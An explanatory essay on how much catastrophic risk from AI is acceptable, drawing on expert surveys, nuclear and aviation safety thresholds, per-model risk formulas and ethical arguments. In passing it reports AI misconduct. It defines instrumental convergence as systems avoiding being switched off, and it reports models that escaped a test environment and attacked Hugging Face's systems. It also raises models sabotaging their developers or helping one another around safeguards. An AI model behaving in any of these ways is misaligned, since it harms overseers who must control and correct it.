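AI experts can be familiar with how to build AI systems but not with the arguments about how those systems could cause a catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, 111 experts rated how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four safety concepts. One safety concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off.

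Almost all the experts knew the basic machine-learning concepts, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Those who knew less about safety concepts worried less about catastrophe. Among experts who knew little about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well or fairly well. The most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about machine-learning concepts.

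Field suggests that some scepticism about catastrophic risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Much of the correlation may come from the roughly ten safety researchers among the experts, whose jobs involve both knowing these concepts and worrying about catastrophe. The sample came mostly from authors at a major machine-learning conference, and only about a tenth of those contacted replied, so worried experts may also have been more likely to take part.

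Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three discussed the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and the texts about danger had much the same effect as the news article.

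Like the Harvard audience's answers, this result gives some support to the view that worried people seek out safety research. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and 87 people divided into four groups are too few to detect a small effect. Spending a year testing whether models deceive their users might change a researcher's mind in a way that no short article could.

### The certainty trough

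People who build a technology may also trust it less than people who merely work with it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, called this pattern the certainty trough. The engineers who produced the evidence about a missile's accuracy knew that some of it was weak. People slightly further from the work, who believed in the programme but had not done the tests, were the most certain. Outsiders who opposed the programme were also uncertain.

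If the idea holds for AI, researchers who train and test the most capable models will be less certain about them than the managers who sell them or the engineers who build products with them. Greater uncertainty can raise a person's estimate of a risk, but it doesn't directly change how much risk they would accept. For example, someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should put it at about 5%, while someone who has ruled out the higher figure would say 0.1%.

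O'Donovan and colleagues cite the prediction but did not test it. When they asked AI researchers in an open question what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named keeping AI under control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. So doing AI research doesn't make most people preoccupied with catastrophe. But the question allowed only one answer, and someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Also, few of these researchers were developers.

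The evidence suggests that people worry less when a technology they work with usually behaves as they expect and they understand how to control it, and more when they know how it can fail. A developer who ships a product every few months gets plenty of reassuring experience, while a colleague who looks for dangerous behaviour every day sees more of how the technology can fail. Ordinary use seems neither to reduce worry nor to increase it, since heavy users and non-users have similar worries.

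### Who joins and who stays

Developers could be more tolerant of risk than the public even if working on AI never changes anyone's mind. People who find the risk acceptable are more likely to take and keep jobs at AI companies.

Suppose 1,000 engineers could work at a certain company. All of them think there is a 2% chance that its work will lead to a catastrophe, but they differ in how much risk they would accept. Those with higher limits are more likely to join and less likely to leave:

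| Highest risk they would accept | Could work there | Join | Still there after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 60 | 30 |
| 1% | 300 | 60 | 40 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 54 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 124 |
| Average limit | 1.4% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Share who find a 2% risk acceptable | 10% | 33% | 44% |

The average limit more than triples, although no engineer's limit has changed. Even after three years, more than half of the remaining staff think the risk is too high. They may stay for the pay or because they think they can reduce the danger. A company can therefore employ many worried people while its staff, on average, tolerate much more risk than the population it hires from.

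Selection can also work in the opposite direction. If half of the most cautious engineers joined to make AI safer, 420 people would join, and their average limit would be 1.6%, close to the average for all 1,000. AI companies with large safety teams may attract many such people. They affect the company's tolerance only if they have a say in its decisions, such as whether to release a model.

People also select themselves into the industry by their risk estimates. Suppose five equally able potential founders would all accept a risk of up to 4%, but estimate the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Only the first two start companies. Their average estimate is 2%, compared with 7.8% for all five, so the industry ends up with the people most likely to have underestimated the risk.

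Selection of this kind almost certainly happens to some extent, and the resignations of 2026 are individual examples. Nobody appears to have measured how large the effect is. To do so, researchers would have to ask job applicants for their estimates and limits before they start work, then compare the answers of those who join, decline, stay and leave. Asking the same people again after a few years would separate selection from the effect of the job itself.

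### Men and women

Most AI researchers are men, and men tend to judge technological risks as lower than women do. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 81% of the AI researchers described themselves as male and 18% as female.

The difference between men and women seems to come partly from how strongly their concerns affect their behaviour. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 16% of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on society, especially on mental health and the environment. Among young, digitally skilled people with serious concerns, the gap exceeded 45 percentage points. Concerns about society were also a stronger predictor of AI use among women than among men.

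One interpretation is that women and men with the same worries differ in how much those worries count against using AI, which would be something like a difference in tolerance. Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's caution may be a reasonable response to real harms and that men's behaviour should not be the standard. But the 45-point gap comes from a narrow subgroup, and the survey sampled different people each year, so it can't show that worry causes women to avoid AI. Deciding not to use a chatbot is also very different from deciding how much risk of catastrophe a company should take.

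Gender may partly reflect other differences. In 1994, James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white men in the United States rated many hazards as less risky than other groups did. About 30% of the white men accounted for most of this difference, and they tended to have more education, higher incomes and more trust in institutions. Such people may be common in the technology industry, but AI companies recruit worldwide, so the American result may not apply to their staff.

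The gender balance of the field could explain only a small part of a large gap in average tolerance. Suppose men's average limit is 2% and women's is 1%. The average is then 1.5% in a population that is half male and 1.8% in a group that is 81% male. Even if women accepted no risk, the second group's average would be only about 1.6 times the first's. Hiring equal numbers of men and women might therefore make a company somewhat more cautious, but it couldn't close a tenfold gap. People who choose to work in AI may also differ from others of their gender. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, female researchers agreed more strongly than male ones that regulators should consider AI's effects on different groups, which suggests that selection doesn't completely remove the difference between men and women.

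### Tests on people who build AI

No study has directly tested any of these mechanisms on staff at the companies that build the most capable models. Researchers have studied voluntary exposure only with other hazards, and the ratings of dread and unfamiliarity for AI come from Italian office workers. The evidence on familiarity is the most relevant, because Field surveyed people who work on AI, but fewer than 20 of them worked in industry. The figures on gender come from chatbot users and researchers who mostly work in universities.

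Choice would be the easiest of these mechanisms to test. Researchers could describe the same 1% risk to developers and the public, telling half of each group that they had voted for the project and the other half that a company had started it without asking them. If the public accepted much less risk in the second case but developers' answers hardly changed, the lack of choice would explain part of the gap, and giving the public a say might narrow it without any change in the technology.

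## From an accepted level of risk to a deployment threshold

A company needs a rule for deciding whether to release a model, whatever the cause of any gap between developer and public tolerance. A deployment threshold is the level of risk or capability above which a company may not release a model without further safeguards. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft have written similar rules for decades, often as numerical limits.

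### Limits on one person's risk

Britain's limits came from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. A working group of HSE officials and outside experts chose the figures, mostly by looking at risks people already ran. HSE set the limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which it found was the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted. For a member of the public living near a large industrial plant, it set the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. It considered a risk broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home.

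Workers have more choice about their jobs than neighbours have about a nearby power station, yet the risk limits for the two groups differ only tenfold. Starr had claimed that people accept a thousand times more risk when they choose it than when it is imposed on them.

A company whose risk falls between the upper and lower limits must reduce it until further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. This duty matters more in practice than the upper limits, which HSE admitted "rarely bite". Even construction workers had only about a 1 in 21,000 risk of death in 1999/2000.

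The figures also reflected what engineers could achieve. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for risk to the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could meet it. Britain's present nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still bases its decisions on the tolerability of risk.

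The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead compared the risk of death from reactors with the risk from other causes. Its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how it set its goals. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an advisory committee proposed trial limits. The commission then held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, asked for public comment, and tested a version of the policy for two years before adopting the final one in 1986.

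Under that policy, the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the limit is 1 in 2 million per year. A similar goal limits cancer deaths from running the plant to 0.1% of cancer deaths from all other causes. The policy was not a regulation, but according to NRC staff it influenced later decisions, including when to require improvements to existing plants.

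Other proposals from the period show how much room there was for disagreement. Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, suggested an upper limit on risk of 1 in 10,000 per person per year and a design target of 1 in 100 million. He set the two far apart to allow for errors in the calculations.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows aircraft failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year at exactly that rate would average one such failure every ten years. If it flew twice as much, it would have twice as many failures and still meet the limit. A limit on failures per conversation with an AI model would have the same weakness, because total failures could grow with use.

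### Limits on large accidents

For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators often use an FN-curve, a graph of the highest frequency they will accept for accidents that kill *N* or more people. The curve slopes downwards, so larger accidents must be rarer.

HSE fixed one point on its curve by treating the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people would happen there more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside oil and chemical installations. After an HSE study and safety improvements, ministers decided that the remaining risk there was just tolerable, and the national limit was based on that one decision.

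On the simplest curve, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a slightly stricter rule that would have raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident counted as about 4,000.

Extending HSE's point along the simplest curve to an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people gives a limit of 1 in 80 billion a year. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale at 1% by 2050, even under slow AI progress. That is about 1 in 2,400 a year, or some 30 million times the limit. But the extrapolation is hard to defend, because HSE warned that its criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam, and because society may gain far more from AI than from a chemical works.

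Copying another industry's curve would not settle the threshold either, because regulators disagree about how often a large accident is acceptable, and an AI catastrophe would be a large accident. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. British rules for transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end, and Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are at the strict end.

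Regulators could instead weigh AI's benefits against its harms directly. Maritime regulators have tried this approach, using aviation revenue to estimate how much benefit justifies one expected death. The method would undervalue AI if much of its benefit came from scientific discoveries that never appear in a company's accounts.

### The steps for AI

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out the steps from a tolerance to a release decision in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, at a time when almost nobody had written about numerical limits for AI:

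1. A regulator or company writes down its risk tolerance as a risk threshold.
2. Assessors build a risk model, which traces how an AI system's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. They use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold.
4. The company tests each model against the capability threshold and adds the safeguards if the model reaches it.

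A threshold based on test results is practical because a company can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen much more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a pandemic. Assessors use that probability to choose the threshold, and the company's staff can then rely mainly on test results.

Whoever sets a risk limit must first decide which harms it covers. American rocket regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million per launch from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but comparing one of the old limits with the new one would make the rules seem about three times as lax. An AI limit for biological attacks alone should likewise be stricter than a limit for every kind of catastrophe.

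For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to limit the increase that AI causes, which requires a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their rivals' models. If each new model may add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk left by the one before, 20 models can raise the risk by two points even though every release meets the limit. Measuring every release against the same fixed baseline would prevent this.

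### Dividing a limit among models

HSE had to decide whether to limit the risk from each reactor or from all of them together. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a modern British reactor programme would be just tolerable. The 1992 revised edition applied the limit to each plant instead. HSE explained that nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and that the government would have to decide on new stations one at a time. The change made the limit easier to apply but removed the cap on total risk.

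Suppose society adopts the 1988 figure for AI and accepts a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. Call this limit *L*. If *n* models are in use and each has the same independent risk *q*, the formula that converts a risk over several years into an annual one also works here, with models in place of years:

*q* = 1 − (1 − *L*)^(1/*n*)

For small risks this is almost exactly *L* / *n*. Five companies with four models each would have 20 models, so each could have a risk of up to 1 in 200,000 a year.

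The models' risks may not be independent. Developers use similar training methods, so one undiscovered flaw could affect every model at once. If a share *c* of each model's risk comes from a cause common to all of them, the limit per model is approximately

*q* = *L* / (*c* + *n*(1 − *c*))

| Models in use | Independent risks | Half the risk shared | 90% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
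| 5 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 505,000 | 1 in 109,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The same tolerance therefore produces per-model limits that differ by a factor of 100. When there are many models, the limit only about doubles if half of each model's risk comes from causes common to all of them. To justify a much higher limit, a company would have to show that nearly all the risk comes from common causes, which would be hard to prove and alarming if true. If every model failed together, people would have no sound model left to help them respond. A rule based only on the chance of at least one catastrophe doesn't account for this, and it gives developers an incentive to build models that share the same weaknesses.

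Counting models is also difficult. A company could present ten specialised versions as one model and claim a single share of the risk for all of them. Models with freely downloadable weights stay in use after their developers stop supporting them, so they keep using up part of the annual limit. Each new company would reduce the share available to existing ones, unless a regulator kept some of the limit in reserve.

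Equal shares are only the simplest choice. A regulator could give most of the limit to a few very capable models and almost none to weak ones, which don't need it. The formula also leaves out interactions, such as one model helping another get around its safeguards, which could make the total risk larger than the sum of the models' individual risks.

### The tolerance inside a capability threshold

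A per-model limit of 1 in 200,000 still has to cover several dangers. If a company divides it equally among four, including biological attacks, the limit for each is 1 in 800,000 a year.

Suppose ten groups a year would ask the model to help them cause a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Without safeguards, the model stays within the limit if its help raises each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 8 million, so the capability threshold belongs at that level. A stronger model might raise each group's chance by 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Its safeguards would have to stop all but one in 800 of the groups.

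The calculation can also be run backwards to find the level of risk a company accepts under its policy, which its managers may never have considered. Suppose the policy gives no probabilities and only requires that a model with the stronger ability have safeguards that stop 99% of such attempts. With ten groups a year, the company is accepting a risk of 1 in 100,000, or eight times the limit. With 100 groups a year, it is accepting 1 in 10,000 under the same policy, so this one danger from this one model uses up society's entire limit.

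All these inputs are invented, but every capability threshold implies a tolerance for some level of risk. The risk accepted under the same threshold falls if laboratories start to screen orders for dangerous DNA more carefully, and rises if more groups want to cause a pandemic.

Without a common number, a company can also unintentionally be much stricter about one danger than another, or simply too strict. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies have tended to ask whether an ability could cause great harm but neglect how likely that harm is, which may lead them to hold back models that few dangerous people could use.

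*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies make their implied tolerance visible by setting thresholds in pairs. One is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a biology test, and the other is a measurable level of protection the company must reach once a model gets that score. The company should use a risk model to show why the protection keeps the remaining risk within the stated tolerance. An outsider could then dispute the estimated number of attackers or the estimated success rate of the safeguards, which is more useful than arguing over whether a risk is "severe".

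### Checking a model before release

If added safeguards can't bring a model's risk below the limit, the company holds the model back. A regulator could also copy HSE's two limits, forbidding release above the upper one and requiring every practicable safeguard between the two.

A check at release comes too late for some dangers. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and that outsiders know little about how companies make that decision. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 escaped from a test environment. If a model might escape or sabotage its developer's work, the threshold has to apply before employees start using it, and perhaps during training.

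The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers several of these steps. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires a company to apply criteria for accepting risk and to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that users get around the safeguards. The company must also explain in a report on the model why it is going ahead with the release.

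A company may express the risk in numbers, as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate" or the combination of "unlikely" and "high impact". Companies may differ as widely as poll respondents over what "moderate" means. A safety margin also has little meaning on a scale of words, because nobody can say how far below "critical" a model should be.

The company first chooses the criteria and decides whether its model meets them. It then has to supply its safety framework to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. The office can question a weak justification, but it doesn't set the criteria. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to meet it.

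California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate them. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a court could more easily find that a company had broken a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

### Whether the probabilities are too uncertain

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to use them. There have been no such catastrophes to count, and researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

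Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that assessors can't divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. A model may also fail in ways its designers never imagined. The researchers compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Nuclear regulators faced a milder version of the problem. The NRC's advisers expected large errors in their estimates, so they proposed separate limits on damage to the reactor's fuel and on the chance of a large release of radioactivity once the fuel had melted. If one estimate was wrong, the other limit would still give some protection. AI regulators could similarly limit both the chance that a model attempts something dangerous and the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it.

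British regulators assumed that factors they couldn't calculate, such as some human errors, would raise the chance of a large release less than tenfold. For AI, the allowance for such factors would have to be far larger. Suppose a company calculates a risk of 1 in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100 a year. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000 a year, almost all of it from the possible mistake. This is 20 times the limit for one of 20 models with independent risks. More precise calculations would hardly help unless they also made the mistake less likely.

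The broad likelihood bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, can replace a single figure when the whole band is on one side of the limit. In the example above, society's limit was 1 in 10,000 a year for all AI together. LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress, or about 1 in 470 a year. Even if that estimate were 20 times too high, the risk would still be over the limit. But a band from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 doesn't show whether a single model meets a limit of 1 in 200,000. For now, numerical limits are better for identifying unacceptable risks than for proving that a model is safe.

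Another option is to forbid specific outcomes or abilities instead of setting a probability threshold. British regulators have banned a few substances outright, including 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because they saw no reliable way to control exposure. A ban on connecting AI to nuclear launch systems could work the same way, since an inspector can check whether the connection exists. Banning an ability is harder, because someone must decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, which means deciding how much risk to accept. A ban on causing a catastrophe gives a company no guidance before release. Read literally, it would forbid every model with any chance of causing one.

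Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung prefer to use numbers to inform decisions without settling them. Companies would use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. An estimate above the risk threshold could oblige a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator with the power to stop the release. The NRC took a similar position in 1982, when it said its numerical guidelines should aid professional judgment without replacing it with formulas.

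This is the most workable approach while estimates remain poor, and companies could adopt it now. Its weakness is that a company could overrule the limit whenever it was inconvenient. Unlike NRC staff, who were judging other people's reactors, an AI company would be overruling a limit on its own product. The limit would restrain the company more if the company had to send its estimate, the limit and its reasons for going ahead to someone who could block the deployment.

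## Arguments over whose tolerance should count

If a company had to meet a risk limit before releasing a model, it would need to know whose limit to meet. The public, experts and developers each have a claim to set the limit, but each claim faces serious objections. Many of these objections are about when it is acceptable for some people to put others in danger.

### The public, because it bears the risk

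The argument for using the public's tolerance is that nobody should put other people in serious danger without their agreement, and that AI developers are doing this to nearly everyone. On this view, developers may take no more risk than the people exposed to it would accept.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares releasing a powerful model to jumping an opening drawbridge in a taxi. The driver wants to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and asks the passengers first. Häggström thinks OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has an even greater duty of restraint than the driver, because billions of people could die and Altman has asked few or none of them.

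Taken literally, the first premise would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of death. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. He pointed out that people who believe in such rights have no principled reason to ignore probabilities below a cut-off such as one in a million, because they think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

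Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if everyone had a veto over risks imposed on them, the result would be "a society of stalemates". You could stop me from driving, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. If only one person in a million objected to advanced AI, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Decker makes a similar objection to the consent argument in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, since people put others at risk of death whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu. These examples show that a right against risk must have exceptions, but leave open whether AI is one of them.

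### When others may put you at risk

Some philosophers have proposed a weaker test than everyone's actual consent, which is what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position was as good as possible, and John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest expected wellbeing. Harsanyi's rule could justify a large risk from AI if the benefits were large enough, while Rawls's ignores how likely each position is. Hypothetical consent therefore can't set a limit on AI risk until people agree on which rule to use.

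T. M. Scanlon judges an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Each person's complaint counts separately, so a small convenience for millions of people can't outweigh one person's death. This seems to rule out driving, since someone will die in a crash. Scanlon answers that a low probability doesn't weaken the victim's complaint, but it does reduce the precautions that others have to take, so people may drive if they drive carefully. For AI, the question would then be whether developers have taken enough care, given how likely and how severe the harm is.

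Some of Scanlon's followers prefer to compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. By this standard, nearly everyone can accept driving, because they gain more from it than they risk. But a person who expects almost no benefit from AI could reasonably reject even a small chance of dying from it.

Smith (2024) suggests in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that the puzzles come from thinking of risk only in terms of probability. One can also ask how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for a harm to happen. When a careful driver kills someone, something unusual has happened, such as a burst tyre. If Evan Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, a catastrophe might not require anything unusual. This could justify treating the risks from driving and AI differently even if they were equally probable,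 although it doesn't produce a numerical limit.

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when others may override it. If a greater total benefit were enough, a factory could poison its neighbours to enrich the rest of the country. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, any resident could stop strangers from driving. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you, and I may have to live near a factory that supplies you if you live near one that supplies me. The whole system must benefit each person exposed to risk. It must also be fair, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only marginally better off than it would be outside the society.

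AI companies would struggle to meet this standard for catastrophic risk. Most people don't impose a comparable danger on developers in return, and a few people receive a very large share of the gains. But Hansson's rule leaves open who judges whether the system is to a person's advantage. A developer who expects AI to cure ageing could sincerely believe that everyone benefits, including people who would refuse the offer. If each person has the final word, any one of them can again veto the risk.

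Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would halt technological progress and asks for collective consent instead. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. A majority vote isn't consent in the medical sense, because the minority can't opt out, but it does give each voter an equal say, unlike a decision by a company's executives. But the result would depend on unstable public opinion, since the same Australians gave answers that implied very different limits.

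### Experts, because lay judgments are unreliable

Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in 1993 that public alarm leads governments to spend heavily on tiny risks while they neglect larger ones. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to set priorities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In his view, people judge risks by quick intuition, so a vivid outcome can frighten them almost as much at odds of one in a million as at one in a thousand. When such mistakes send money to the wrong hazard, people die who could have been saved. Experts are more likely to compare the numbers deliberately, so Sunstein would give more authority to expert agencies insulated from politics.

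The argument allows that the public may fear AI too little as well as too much. Sunstein (2006) says in *Misfearing* that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. In the LEAP survey, experts expected more harm from smaller AI disasters than the public did. Giving experts the decision could therefore lead to stricter rules, even if a developer hopes for more permissive ones.

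*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a review of Sunstein's book, argues that he mistakes differences in values for errors. People's views of a hazard partly express what kind of society they want, including how much power companies should have over individuals. In Slovic's earlier surveys, lay people weighed control and the potential for disaster as well as annual deaths. An agency that counts only deaths has already decided that fairness and control don't matter. Kahan and colleagues do suggest that expert cost-benefit analysis could be defended as a way to keep a divisive struggle between world views out of the law.

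Sunstein replies that culture is one source of people's mistakes. In his view, someone who fears nuclear power because their friends do hasn't weighed any values. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that world views affect experts' assessments too, and that officials committed to democracy must not simply dismiss the public's perceptions as failures of reasoning.

A later experiment tested whether careful reasoning removes the influence of culture. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces the research back to this dispute. Participants interpreted a table of figures said to come from a study of either a skin cream or a ban on carrying guns. Those who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream table correctly, but with the gun table they tended to use their skill only when the obvious reading contradicted their politics. As a result,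 they disagreed with each other more than people who were bad with numbers did. Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results, so it is only modest evidence against the idea that experts set their values aside.

Both sides are partly right, and correcting the facts can help separate values from errors. Suppose a woman opposes a new model because she thinks it has killed thousands of people. If she drops her objection when she learns that it hasn't, the objection rested on a factual mistake. If she instead objects because nobody asked her, statistics won't change her mind, and an agency has no grounds for treating her objection as an error.

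Even a perfect forecaster would have no special authority over how much risk is acceptable. A cardiologist may know that an operation carries a 2% risk of death, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide that the patient should take the risk. Häggström quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a risk of up to 2% that AI causes human extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. A 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths among people alive today. Aaronson's knowledge of computing makes his estimates worth hearing, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt his limit.

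Experts can still show people when their own limits on risk conflict. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying and also accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe may have to give up one of these positions, but it is up to them which one. Hansson points out that for a lay person, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk, and that rationality doesn't require anyone to treat experts as infallible.

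### Developers, because they build the systems

Developers can appeal to the freedom to innovate, to their superior knowledge and to the fact that they share the danger. The argument from freedom is that people may try new things unless someone can show a good reason to stop them. Inventors who needed permission in advance might never have developed electricity or cars. But the usual defence of liberty does not cover actions that endanger others, as AI development does. The argument works best for everyday risks, because people can stop using a bad product, courts can compensate its victims and the company can correct its mistakes, none of which is possible after extinction.

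The argument from knowledge is that people outside the laboratories misjudge how AI behaves. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes Dario Amodei as writing that "people who don't build AI systems every day are wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory experience shows the theories are mistaken, Amodei should explain how. Even if Amodei is right, his experience supports only his estimate of the risk, so the objection to the cardiologist applies to him too. A bridge engineer may know better than anyone how likely a bridge is to collapse, but we don't let the engineer decide how many deaths would be acceptable.

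The argument from shared danger is similar to trusting pilots because they would die in the same crash as their passengers. But passengers have chosen to board, and a pilot who badly wants to get home may accept worse weather than they would. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, distinguishes between people who are exposed to a risk, people who benefit from it and people who make decisions about it, and looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. Developers have all three roles. Most of the public are exposed and receive some benefit, but have almost no part in the decision.

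A developer's wish to survive may increase the risk they are willing to take. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. These people will die anyway if nothing changes, and superintelligence might save them, whereas humanity could outlast them by a very long time.

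None of these arguments gives developers a right to endanger other people. The marginal-risk defence may excuse a company for taking part in a race it can't stop, but it doesn't give the company authority to decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

### Delay also costs lives

A limit strict enough to hold back AI could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might be able to prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, while critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

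In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that it immediately kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 97%. That limit comes from the same formula, *B* / (*B* + *H*), with a gain *B* of 1,360 years and a loss *H* of 40. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

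The next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. If researchers cut the risk by a fraction *g* each year, it declines continuously at a rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

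With Bostrom's values of 1/40 for *m*₀ and 1/1,400 for *m*₁, the results are:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Research cuts the risk by a relative amount, so a 10% cut lowers a 20% risk to 18%. When research barely lowers the risk, waiting leads to more deaths and gains almost nothing, so people should accept an enormous risk immediately.

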